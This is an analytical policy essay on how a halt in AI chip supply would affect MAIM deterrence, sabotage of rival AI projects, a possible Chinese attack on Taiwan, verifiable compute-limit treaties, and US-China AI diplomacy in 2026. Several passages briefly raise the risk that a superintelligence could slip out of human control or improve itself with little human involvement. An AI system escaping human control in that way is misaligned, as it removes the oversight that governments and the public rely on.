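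MAIM is based on the fear that a state with the only superintelligence could dominate all the others. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that an American promise to use such a system peacefully would not reassure Russia, for example. Rivals might also fear that the state building it would lose control of it. They would therefore threaten to disable the project before it succeeded. A government that expected sabotage would have less reason to start, and might agree to inspections instead.

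MAIM is meant mainly to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors with very little human involvement. Even a lead of a few months could then become overwhelming. Under MAIM, governments would tell one another which activities they considered intolerable and respond in steps, so that a rival had a chance to stop before the conflict got worse. They would also avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that rivals could no longer disable them.

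Under MAD, a country threatens to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM it threatens to act first, against a project that may not yet have harmed anyone. MAIM therefore depends much more on knowing what the rival is doing.

### Whether rivals could see what they were supposed to stop

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI progress comes in small steps, so a rival could always take one more without giving anyone a clear reason to attack. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from MIRI, a research institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, adds that developers can improve a model considerably after training it. Developers themselves can't reliably predict how capable their next model will be, and a foreign intelligence service would know even less.

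Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats do not need precise limits. American generals have suggested they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect a recursion to take months or years, long enough for rivals to notice. Inspections would make detection easier, but MIRI identifies a circular problem, because a government would need to know what its rival was doing to make a believable threat, and it would need the threat to get inspectors in.

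The comparison with cyberattacks is only partly convincing. A country whose power grid fails knows something has happened, even if it doesn't know who did it. Under MAIM, a government might have to act on a guess about what a lab would achieve next year.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes how such a guess could go wrong. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was close to superintelligence, when it was preparing a national cloud service. They could also miss a real breakthrough. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, surprised officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations with its R1 model in January 2025, partly because it had relied on better algorithms instead of more computing power.

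A supply halt would make both kinds of mistake easier to make. Governments would have ordinary reasons to hoard chips and combine their labs' clusters, which other states could mistake for a bid for superintelligence. Unable to add chips, labs would also rely more on better algorithms, which satellites cannot photograph. So although a rival's chips would be easier to count once deliveries stopped, the count would be a poorer guide to its progress.

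### Whether sabotage would work

A government might be unable to stop a rival's AI project even if it knew exactly what it wanted to stop. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats an argument he had made earlier with two RAND colleagues, that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney note that a country could rebuild its data centres or move its training elsewhere. The MIRI essay reaches a similar conclusion, based partly on tabletop exercises in which players representing the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects. In the exercises its author had seen, sabotage slowed AI development but never stopped it. The author acknowledges that the sample is small, and the results may reflect the rules of the games as much as the real world.

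Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large to hide easily underground. They also think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. In their view, MAIM would have some value even if sabotage only delayed a rival, because the threat could push the rival towards less risky research and force it to spend money on protection.

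A halt in chip supply would strengthen the argument that attacks on data centres could set back a rival's AI development. The objection that a government could rebuild a cluster would be much weaker if it couldn't buy chips. The objection that it could move the work elsewhere would hold for longer in the United States, which has many chips outside its leading labs. China would have fewer to fall back on, but having fewer data centres could also make it easier for China to protect or conceal the most important ones.

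The halt would also weaken another RAND objection, that a threat of sabotage gives a government no reason to stop because it would lose its project either way. This is a good argument in normal times, when a government that gives in and one that is attacked both lose the project and can both soon buy more chips. In a halt, a government that gives in keeps its chips and can use them for medicine, business or less threatening research, while one that refuses may go years without replacing those it loses. The threat should therefore be more persuasive, as long as both governments believe the attack would succeed and the attacker would leave them alone if they complied.

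The danger of escalation remains. Wildeford and Delaney cite a 2018 American nuclear policy review that raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If the Chinese government took this seriously, it might accept an American lead in AI rather than risk nuclear war. Mazarr fears instead that each side would watch the other so anxiously that a misunderstanding could start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is fair, but it doesn't show that announcing threats in advance would make the race safer.

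A halt in chip supplies would make sabotage more harmful without making it easier to know when sabotage was justified. That seems worse than the situation MAIM's critics worried about in 2025, when the victim of a mistaken attack could have replaced the chips it lost.

### Whether to protect data centres or leave them exposed

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each makes its own harder to disable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making American AI more resilient. Both proposals draw on the Cold War, when each side avoided a first strike because it knew the other could survive one and retaliate. MAIM's supporters worry that a heavily protected project would look like preparation for a bid for dominance, and that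 rivals might panic or attack before the protection was finished.

Mazarr's approach depends on his view that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one country can defeat all the others. If he is right, governments would have little to gain from attacking early. But if recursive self-improvement could produce a decisive lead within months, a rival might find it much harder to keep a promise not to attack.

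Data centres would be harder to protect once a halt in chip supplies had begun. Suppose a country keeps a fifth of its chips idle at separate sites as a reserve. While its stock is growing 2.6-fold a year, new deliveries replace the lost computing power in about three months. In a halt, it goes without that fifth for as long as it keeps the reserve. It could instead spread its working chips among more sites, but they would then be harder to use together for a single training run. Labs that feared falling behind would probably resist both measures, so a government that wanted resilient data centres would do better to build them while chips were still arriving.

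### What leaders would have to believe

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from growing stronger later. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) use three scenarios to assess the risk of such an attack in the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and they think a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

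RAND later published the research as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. In his newsletter *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) quotes the four factors that the paper identifies as most important: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

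A supply halt would at first reduce the expected shift in power, because neither side could pull ahead by adding chips. Leaders might still fear that the rival would make a breakthrough on its existing clusters or reopen its factories. An attack would do more lasting damage, but so would retaliation. Whether conflict seemed inevitable would depend largely on what had stopped the supply. After an earthquake, leaders might still expect to settle their disputes peacefully, but during a blockade of Taiwan they might think that war had effectively begun.

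RAND found that the risk of an attack would be highest if leaders expected AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they thought these would come quickly and give the first country to develop it a lasting lead. If they also thought they could use force without starting a general war, they might risk an attack. Leaders who expected AI to spread slowly through the economy and the armed forces would have more time to catch up and less reason to attack.

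In Clark's view, people who advise governments on AI may help leaders prepare by persuading them that AI could transform the balance of power, but this may also make an attack more likely. Keeping quiet doesn't seem much safer, because leaders would then have to form their views during a crisis, perhaps from alarming intelligence reports.

Under MAIM, the country that is behind threatens the leader, but Burdette and Demelash of RAND think the country that already has AGI is more likely to attack. One possible reason is that the leader would know what its own AGI could do, whereas a country that was behind would have to rely on a forecast. The leader might also expect its new weapons to protect it from retaliation. If the United States reached AGI first during a halt, an attack could therefore come from the United States as well as from China.

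Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 2026) recommends that Washington run an exercise on how and when it could try to prevent a Chinese AGI. The options it wants officials to consider include military strikes as well as diplomacy and espionage. William Hartung, an arms analyst, called the idea reckless because it could start a war between nuclear powers over what a data centre might later do. The exercise might persuade officials that Hartung is right, but Beijing could take it as a sign that Washington is preparing to attack.

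CNAS found that AGI was becoming more important to Beijing but was not the guiding aim it was in Silicon Valley. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also reports that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. In 2026 Beijing left 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, which it would hardly have done if it had expected AGI to decide the balance of power within a year or two. But its view could change quickly if an American lab produced something with obvious military value.

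### Whether China would attack Taiwan to cut off American chips

Many people have called Taiwan's chip industry its "silicon shield", because they thought China would not want to destroy factories it depends on. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) argues that American export controls have weakened this shield. China gets few of Taiwan's best chips, while American labs rely on them. If Chinese leaders thought the United States was about to gain an insurmountable lead in AI, they might see an attack on Taiwan as a way both to take the island and to slow American AI.

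This advantage would not last. TSMC is building factories in Arizona, but in 2025 chips made there still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick did not expect the United States to have much independence from Taiwan before 2030. After that, an attack would do less damage to American AI, so Chinese leaders might prefer to act early. Japan's leaders had much the same reason to act in 1941, when they expected their position to get worse and could not trust any deal to prevent it.

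Other dates make the late 2020s seem more dangerous. Xi Jinping has ordered China's armed forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027. The Communist Party holds its next congress late that year, and Taiwan and the United States both hold presidential elections in 2028. Some technology executives expect AGI in the same period. But being ready to invade doesn't mean planning to, and the closeness of these dates is weak evidence that China would attack.

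Factories are in one respect a more valuable target than data centres. When the stock of chips grows 2.6-fold in a year, the chips added that year amount to 1.6 times the stock at its start. Stopping Taiwan's production for a year could therefore deprive American companies of more compute than destroying every chip they already had. Existing chips would then be the only large source of compute left to attack, so a war that began with Taiwan's factories could give both sides a new reason to attack data centres.

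But stopping American growth would not let China catch up quickly. If Huawei added four units in the first year and then doubled its output every year, China would have 70 units after four years, almost level with the United States at 72. By then the United States would probably have more factories of its own. Huawei also might not have enough foreign memory to grow that fast. To catch up sooner, China would have to attack American data centres too, and most of those are in the United States.

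Powers-Riggs and Bresnick consider Taiwan mainly a political question for the Communist Party, because the party has tied its legitimacy to unification. They do not claim that AI would be the main reason for an invasion. They also give several reasons why Xi might wait. China's economy is fragile, and corruption scandals and a lack of combat experience raise doubts about its armed forces. Its leaders may also think predictions of AGI are exaggerated and prefer to focus on using AI in industry and the military.

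With these caveats, the argument is plausible but limited. The prospect of slowing American AI is unlikely to persuade a Chinese government to start a war it otherwise wanted to avoid. If the government was already close to invading, that prospect could lead it to act sooner or make the loss of the factories seem acceptable, but it would still have to accept severe damage to the rest of China's economy.

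American policies that reduce China's incentive to attack Taiwan can also have drawbacks. Selling China more chips made in Taiwan would give Beijing more to lose from an attack, but it would also narrow the American lead in AI. Building chip factories in Arizona reduces what China could gain from an attack, but only once those factories can operate without Taiwan. Until then, their progress could make Beijing feel that it has limited time to act. Advanced packaging in the United States would do the most to shorten that period.

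## Whether a shortage would make limits on AI training easier to agree

A government could propose a training limit instead of attacking a rival's chips. Both countries would agree to cap the compute they use to train AI models. No two governments are known to have agreed to such a limit. A chip shortage would arguably make agreement easier. The usual precedent for such a deal is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which stopped a race to build battleships.

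### How five navies limited their battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan planned fleets they could hardly afford. American plans would have produced a fleet of 50 modern battleships, and Japan's parliament had approved eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. Congress disliked the expense, and Britain was cutting its budget. In November 1921 the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that everyone stop building for ten years and scrap many of their ships, including unfinished ones.

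The treaty limited the total weight of each country's battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could keep 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The United States had to scrap 30 existing or planned ships, Britain 23 and Japan 17.

Japan's naval doctrine called for 70 per cent of American strength, so many of its officers hated the 60 per cent limit it received at the Washington Naval Conference. But Japan's economy was less than a fifth the size of America's, and an open race would have left it further behind. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Katō Tomosaburō, the head of Japan's delegation, saw that the Americans would have to shrink their fleet too. The United States and Britain also promised not to build new bases in much of the Pacific.

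Battleships were easy to limit in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 because they took years to build and other countries could count them without inspectors. A ship's weight was harder to check, and Italy later built cruisers well above the permitted size. Steel was not scarce in 1921, so the treaty shows that expense can lead to limits but is only indirect evidence about the effect of scarcity. The treaty also saved taxpayers money, whereas a training limit would mostly stop private companies from spending their own, so voters would have less reason to want one.

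The Washington treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit the number of cruisers. Navies therefore began competing to build cruisers of exactly that size. A conference in Geneva failed to stop them in 1927, and a treaty signed in London in 1930 finally limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The Washington treaty also let navies convert unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, and two of the carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor were such conversions. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired at the end of 1936.

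### What a halt would change in the bargaining

When chips are plentiful, a promise to stop buying them is risky because a rival that broke its own promise would get far ahead. At the recent pace of growth, a country that kept its promise for a year would have 38 per cent of the compute it could have had. If chip deliveries halted, neither side could get ahead by buying more, but a government could still move existing chips to one lab. If the United States again had 72 of the world's 100 units of compute, giving its leading lab the 22 that serve other users would raise that lab from 10 units to 32.

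During a halt in chip deliveries, a limit could require a smaller or larger sacrifice than usual, depending on what it restricts. A promise to add no chips, like the battleship holiday, requires no sacrifice when there are none to add, but it also restrains nobody until deliveries resume. A ceiling on training could require a larger sacrifice than usual, because scarce compute is worth more and labs would be giving up a use of chips they could not replace. Labs could offset some of that loss by renting those chips to other users at crisis prices.

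Better algorithms could let labs get around a ceiling on training compute, much as cruisers let navies get around limits on battleships. Suppose researchers halve the compute needed to train a model of a given quality every eight months. After two years, a lab that obeyed the ceiling could train a model that would once have needed eight times the permitted compute. A halt in chip supplies would push labs towards this research because they could not add hardware. Governments could lower the ceiling each year to compensate, but they would have to agree on how fast algorithms were improving, which would be hard because labs keep their best methods secret.

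A limit based on existing chips would also preserve the American lead. The naval ratio was close to the existing fleets, since Japan had about 55 per cent as many capital ships as the United States and accepted 60 per cent. China has about 14 per cent as much compute as the United States, or 10 units to its 72. To reach 60 per cent, China would have to grow to 43 units, or the United States would have to shut down 55. Beijing would probably prefer an equal ceiling on the size of each training run. Washington would find that harder to accept, although American companies could still serve many more users than Chinese ones.

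Leaders sometimes make agreements after a crisis that they would not have made before it. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. An earthquake that stopped Taiwan's fabs might have a similar effect. A blockade of Taiwan would be much less likely to lead to an agreement, because the governments that needed to agree would be on opposite sides of it. The five powers that agreed to limit their navies in 1922 had recently been allies, and even they needed separate agreements on China and the Pacific.

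### What treaties over scarce water suggest

Countries have signed hundreds of agreements on shared rivers, so researchers can compare how much water countries had with how well they cooperated. In *Scarperation*, Dinar, Dinar and Kurukulasuriya (2007) found that treaty cooperation between countries sharing a river increased with water scarcity up to a point and then fell.

One explanation is that countries agree to a water treaty only when water is scarce enough to cause a problem but plentiful enough for sharing to solve it. Suppose two countries each need 40 units of water a year. If the river carries 200 units, they have nothing to negotiate. If it carries 70, each can give up five and avoid a dispute. If it carries 30, any division leaves at least one country desperately short, and the upstream country may keep all of it.

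Dinar and colleagues studied long-term scarcity, so their curve may not describe a sudden halt in supply. Factors other than scarcity also mattered, since better-governed countries cooperated more, and some could import crops that need a lot of water instead of signing a treaty. River-sharing countries with a treaty may also differ from those without one in ways the data do not capture.

Hummel (2017), in *Relative Water Scarcity and Country Relations along Cross-Boundary Rivers*, studied sudden water shortages using monthly data on two rivers that five Central Asian countries share. Unusually dry periods made both cooperation and conflict more likely. She argues that a government cannot build a desalination plant or change its farming in one season, so it has to deal with its neighbours. Governments also could not build a fab in time to escape a chip halt. However, Hummel cites work by Marit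 Brochmann and Paul Hensel, who found that scarcity makes talks over a river more likely to start but less likely to succeed.

An existing treaty seems to reduce the risk of conflict when water runs short. Tir and Stinnett (2012), in *Weathering climate change*, studied military conflict between countries with river treaties from 1950 to 2000. Scarcity raised the risk of conflict, but strong treaties, with features such as joint monitoring, a way to settle disputes, enforcement, and an international organisation with some authority, offset that risk. Tir and Stinnett suggest that studies finding no link between scarcity and conflict may have missed the link because institutions were already preventing conflict.

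If chips followed the same curve, the shortage of 2026 may have been too mild to produce a limit, since the world's compute still grew 2.6-fold in a year. A total halt in chip supply might be too severe. A partial halt that both governments expected to last would be more promising. The comparison is loose, though, because a river treaty gives both countries water, and all either government would gain from a training limit is the other's restraint.

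### Counting chips and checking what they do

The most detailed proposal comes from MIRI, an institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. It would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 model used. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, because a limit on hardware alone would become weaker every year.

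An H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed would take about 29,000 days to do the 10²⁴ operations in such a run, so a thousand chips would take 29 days and sixteen would take five years. This helps explain why the draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites.

Inspectors would first have to find the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking the chips themselves, because secret data centres may be hard to detect and many small ones can work together on one training run. Inspectors could visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that nobody removes any. These inspections need no new technology, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors in.

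A halt in chip production would make verification easier in one respect. Inspectors could concentrate on counting the existing stock once, instead of following millions of new chips each year from the fabs to their owners. But records are worst for the existing stock, especially for chips smuggled into China. Even if smugglers brought in only 290,000 H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's lowest estimate, those chips could do about 900 times the permitted amount of training in 90 days if someone could link them.

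Hidden chips also stay important for longer when nobody can add new ones. Suppose a country conceals a million H100-equivalents when the world has 20 million. If the world's stock grows 2.6-fold in a year, their share falls from 5 per cent to less than 2 per cent. If production halts, their share stays at about 5 per cent. Although a halt makes chips easier to count, it also makes an error in the count more harmful.

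Inspectors would then have to check what the chips were doing. One method, called compute accounting, compares the hours that chips were available with the work their owner can prove they did. Suppose a site runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, a total of 7.2 million chip-hours. A training run of 10²⁴ operations needs about 700,000. If inspectors can confirm that 7 million hours went to running finished models for customers, the remaining 200,000 are too few for a violation. If they can confirm only 6 million, 1.2 million are unexplained, and the site could have broken the limit. Inspectors would also have to add up the unexplained hours at different sites, since a government could split one run among several.

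Inspectors could confirm some of this work by repeating it in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak secrets, but no such centre exists. They could also restrict the connections between groups of chips. Chips training a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a chatbot's answers are only text. A group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow one to the outside could therefore serve customers but would be of little use in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could set up such groups with minor changes to existing equipment.

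Other methods depend on new hardware. Servers in known places could estimate a chip's location by timing its replies to their signals, since a distant chip takes longer to reply. Manufacturers would have to build this feature into new chips or attach a second processor to old ones, and a spy who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. A halt would stop owners from replacing old chips with more secure ones. One design, a tamper-resistant processor for existing AI chips, might take less than two years to develop and test, but someone would then have to manufacture it.

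Most of the verification methods Scher and Thiergart reviewed need years of research. If governments began that research only after supplies had stopped, they would at first have to rely on inspectors and cameras, which are the hardest methods to accept because they could expose military and commercial secrets. The MIRI draft would allow governments to disrupt forbidden projects as a last resort, but threatening to do so has the same dangers as other threats of sabotage.

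### When racing gives way to restraint

Whether a country would obey a limit depends on what it could gain before anyone caught it. Suppose a cheater gains *g* units of advantage a month for *m* months, and each unit is worth *v* points. Getting caught costs *c* points. Cheating pays if

*g* × *m* × *v* > *c*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cheater in normal times gains four units a month for five months, each worth one point, and loses 12 points when caught. It ends up 8 points ahead. In a halt, it can gain only one unit a month, by moving existing chips, but each unit is worth two points. Over the same five months it gains 10 points, loses 12 and ends up 2 points behind.

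Suppose also that each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 4 if both race. A country that holds back while its rival races gets nothing.

| One country's choice | Rival's choice | Its points in normal times | Its points in a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | Restrain | 10 | 10 |
| Restrain | Race | 0 | 0 |
| Race | Restrain | 18 | 8 |
| Race | Race | 4 | 4 |

In normal times, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In the halt, each country does best by copying the other, so the situation becomes an assurance game, or stag hunt. If *p* is the chance that the rival restrains itself, restraint is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* is more than two thirds. The halt makes a deal possible, but each side still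 needs to be fairly confident that the other will restrain itself, and inspections are meant to provide that confidence.

The result is sensitive to the numbers. If hidden chips let the cheater escape detection for eight months instead of five, it gains 16 points and cheating is worthwhile again. The value of compute matters even more. In the earlier price illustration, a halt made compute 6.25 times as expensive. If its strategic value rose as much, the cheater would gain about 31 points and be more tempted than before the halt. A shortage therefore encourages restraint only if it reduces what a cheater can secretly gain by more than it raises the value of each gain.

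Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied a different problem in *Racing to the Precipice*, a model in which teams can develop AI faster by neglecting safety. The winner's level of safety is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. When two teams know each other's abilities, the size of the leader's lead limits how safe it can be and still win. Suppose the follower must be 30 percentage points less safe than the leader to overtake it, and values a safe victory by the leader half as much as its own. The leader can then choose 60 per cent safety, because the follower would have to drop to 30 per cent to win, which is worth no more to it than losing.

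If the follower instead considers losing as bad as a disaster, the leader can manage only 30 per cent. A halt that preserved a large American lead might therefore allow more caution, but if a war had caused the halt, greater hostility could cancel the benefit. In the model, teams that know more about one another's abilities also take more risks on average, because they can see when the race is close. Counting chips without limiting their use might therefore increase risk-taking. The model contains no treaties, however, so it offers little evidence about the effect of the same information once both sides had agreed to one.

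### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments had a forum for discussing AI by late 2026, but its stated purpose was much narrower than a training limit. When Xi visited Washington in September, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to create a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both official versions, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. Trump claimed that Xi liked the name. Beijing said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

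In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country could trigger a warning. Both governments would first need to make their own companies report such incidents and agree on which were serious enough to pass on. The two countries would also use the dialogue to share methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support, because China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. On 10 November, Bessent said the countries had to work together to reduce risks while competing.

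Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington released its new chip restrictions. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that used AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific military limits, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had made a similar but narrower agreement about decisions to use nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

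Others wanted much stricter limits. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. On 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, a co-author of the MAIM proposal and by then Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humans controlling a vastly smarter system. He urged researchers to leave the "default path" but, in the passages VOA quotes, did not ask for a pause. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, shared his essay and called for a pause.

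Trump had said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and in Shenzhen he opposed international rules that would "stifle" AI. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, he was open to moderate safety rules that he and Xi could work on together, but not to any that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". He also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". If Trump believes that, he has little reason to give up a lead, especially while new chips are still arriving.

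A halt in chip supply would weaken Trump's economic objection, because much of the growth he wanted to protect would already have stopped, but the strategic objection would remain. Bessent says the United States must stay ahead because its own labs are the best defence against Chinese models, and he would probably argue this more urgently if those labs could not get new chips. The incident channel could still be useful. If Washington moved chips from advertisers to a single lab, for example, it could use the channel to tell Beijing what the lab was doing and offer to let inspectors check.
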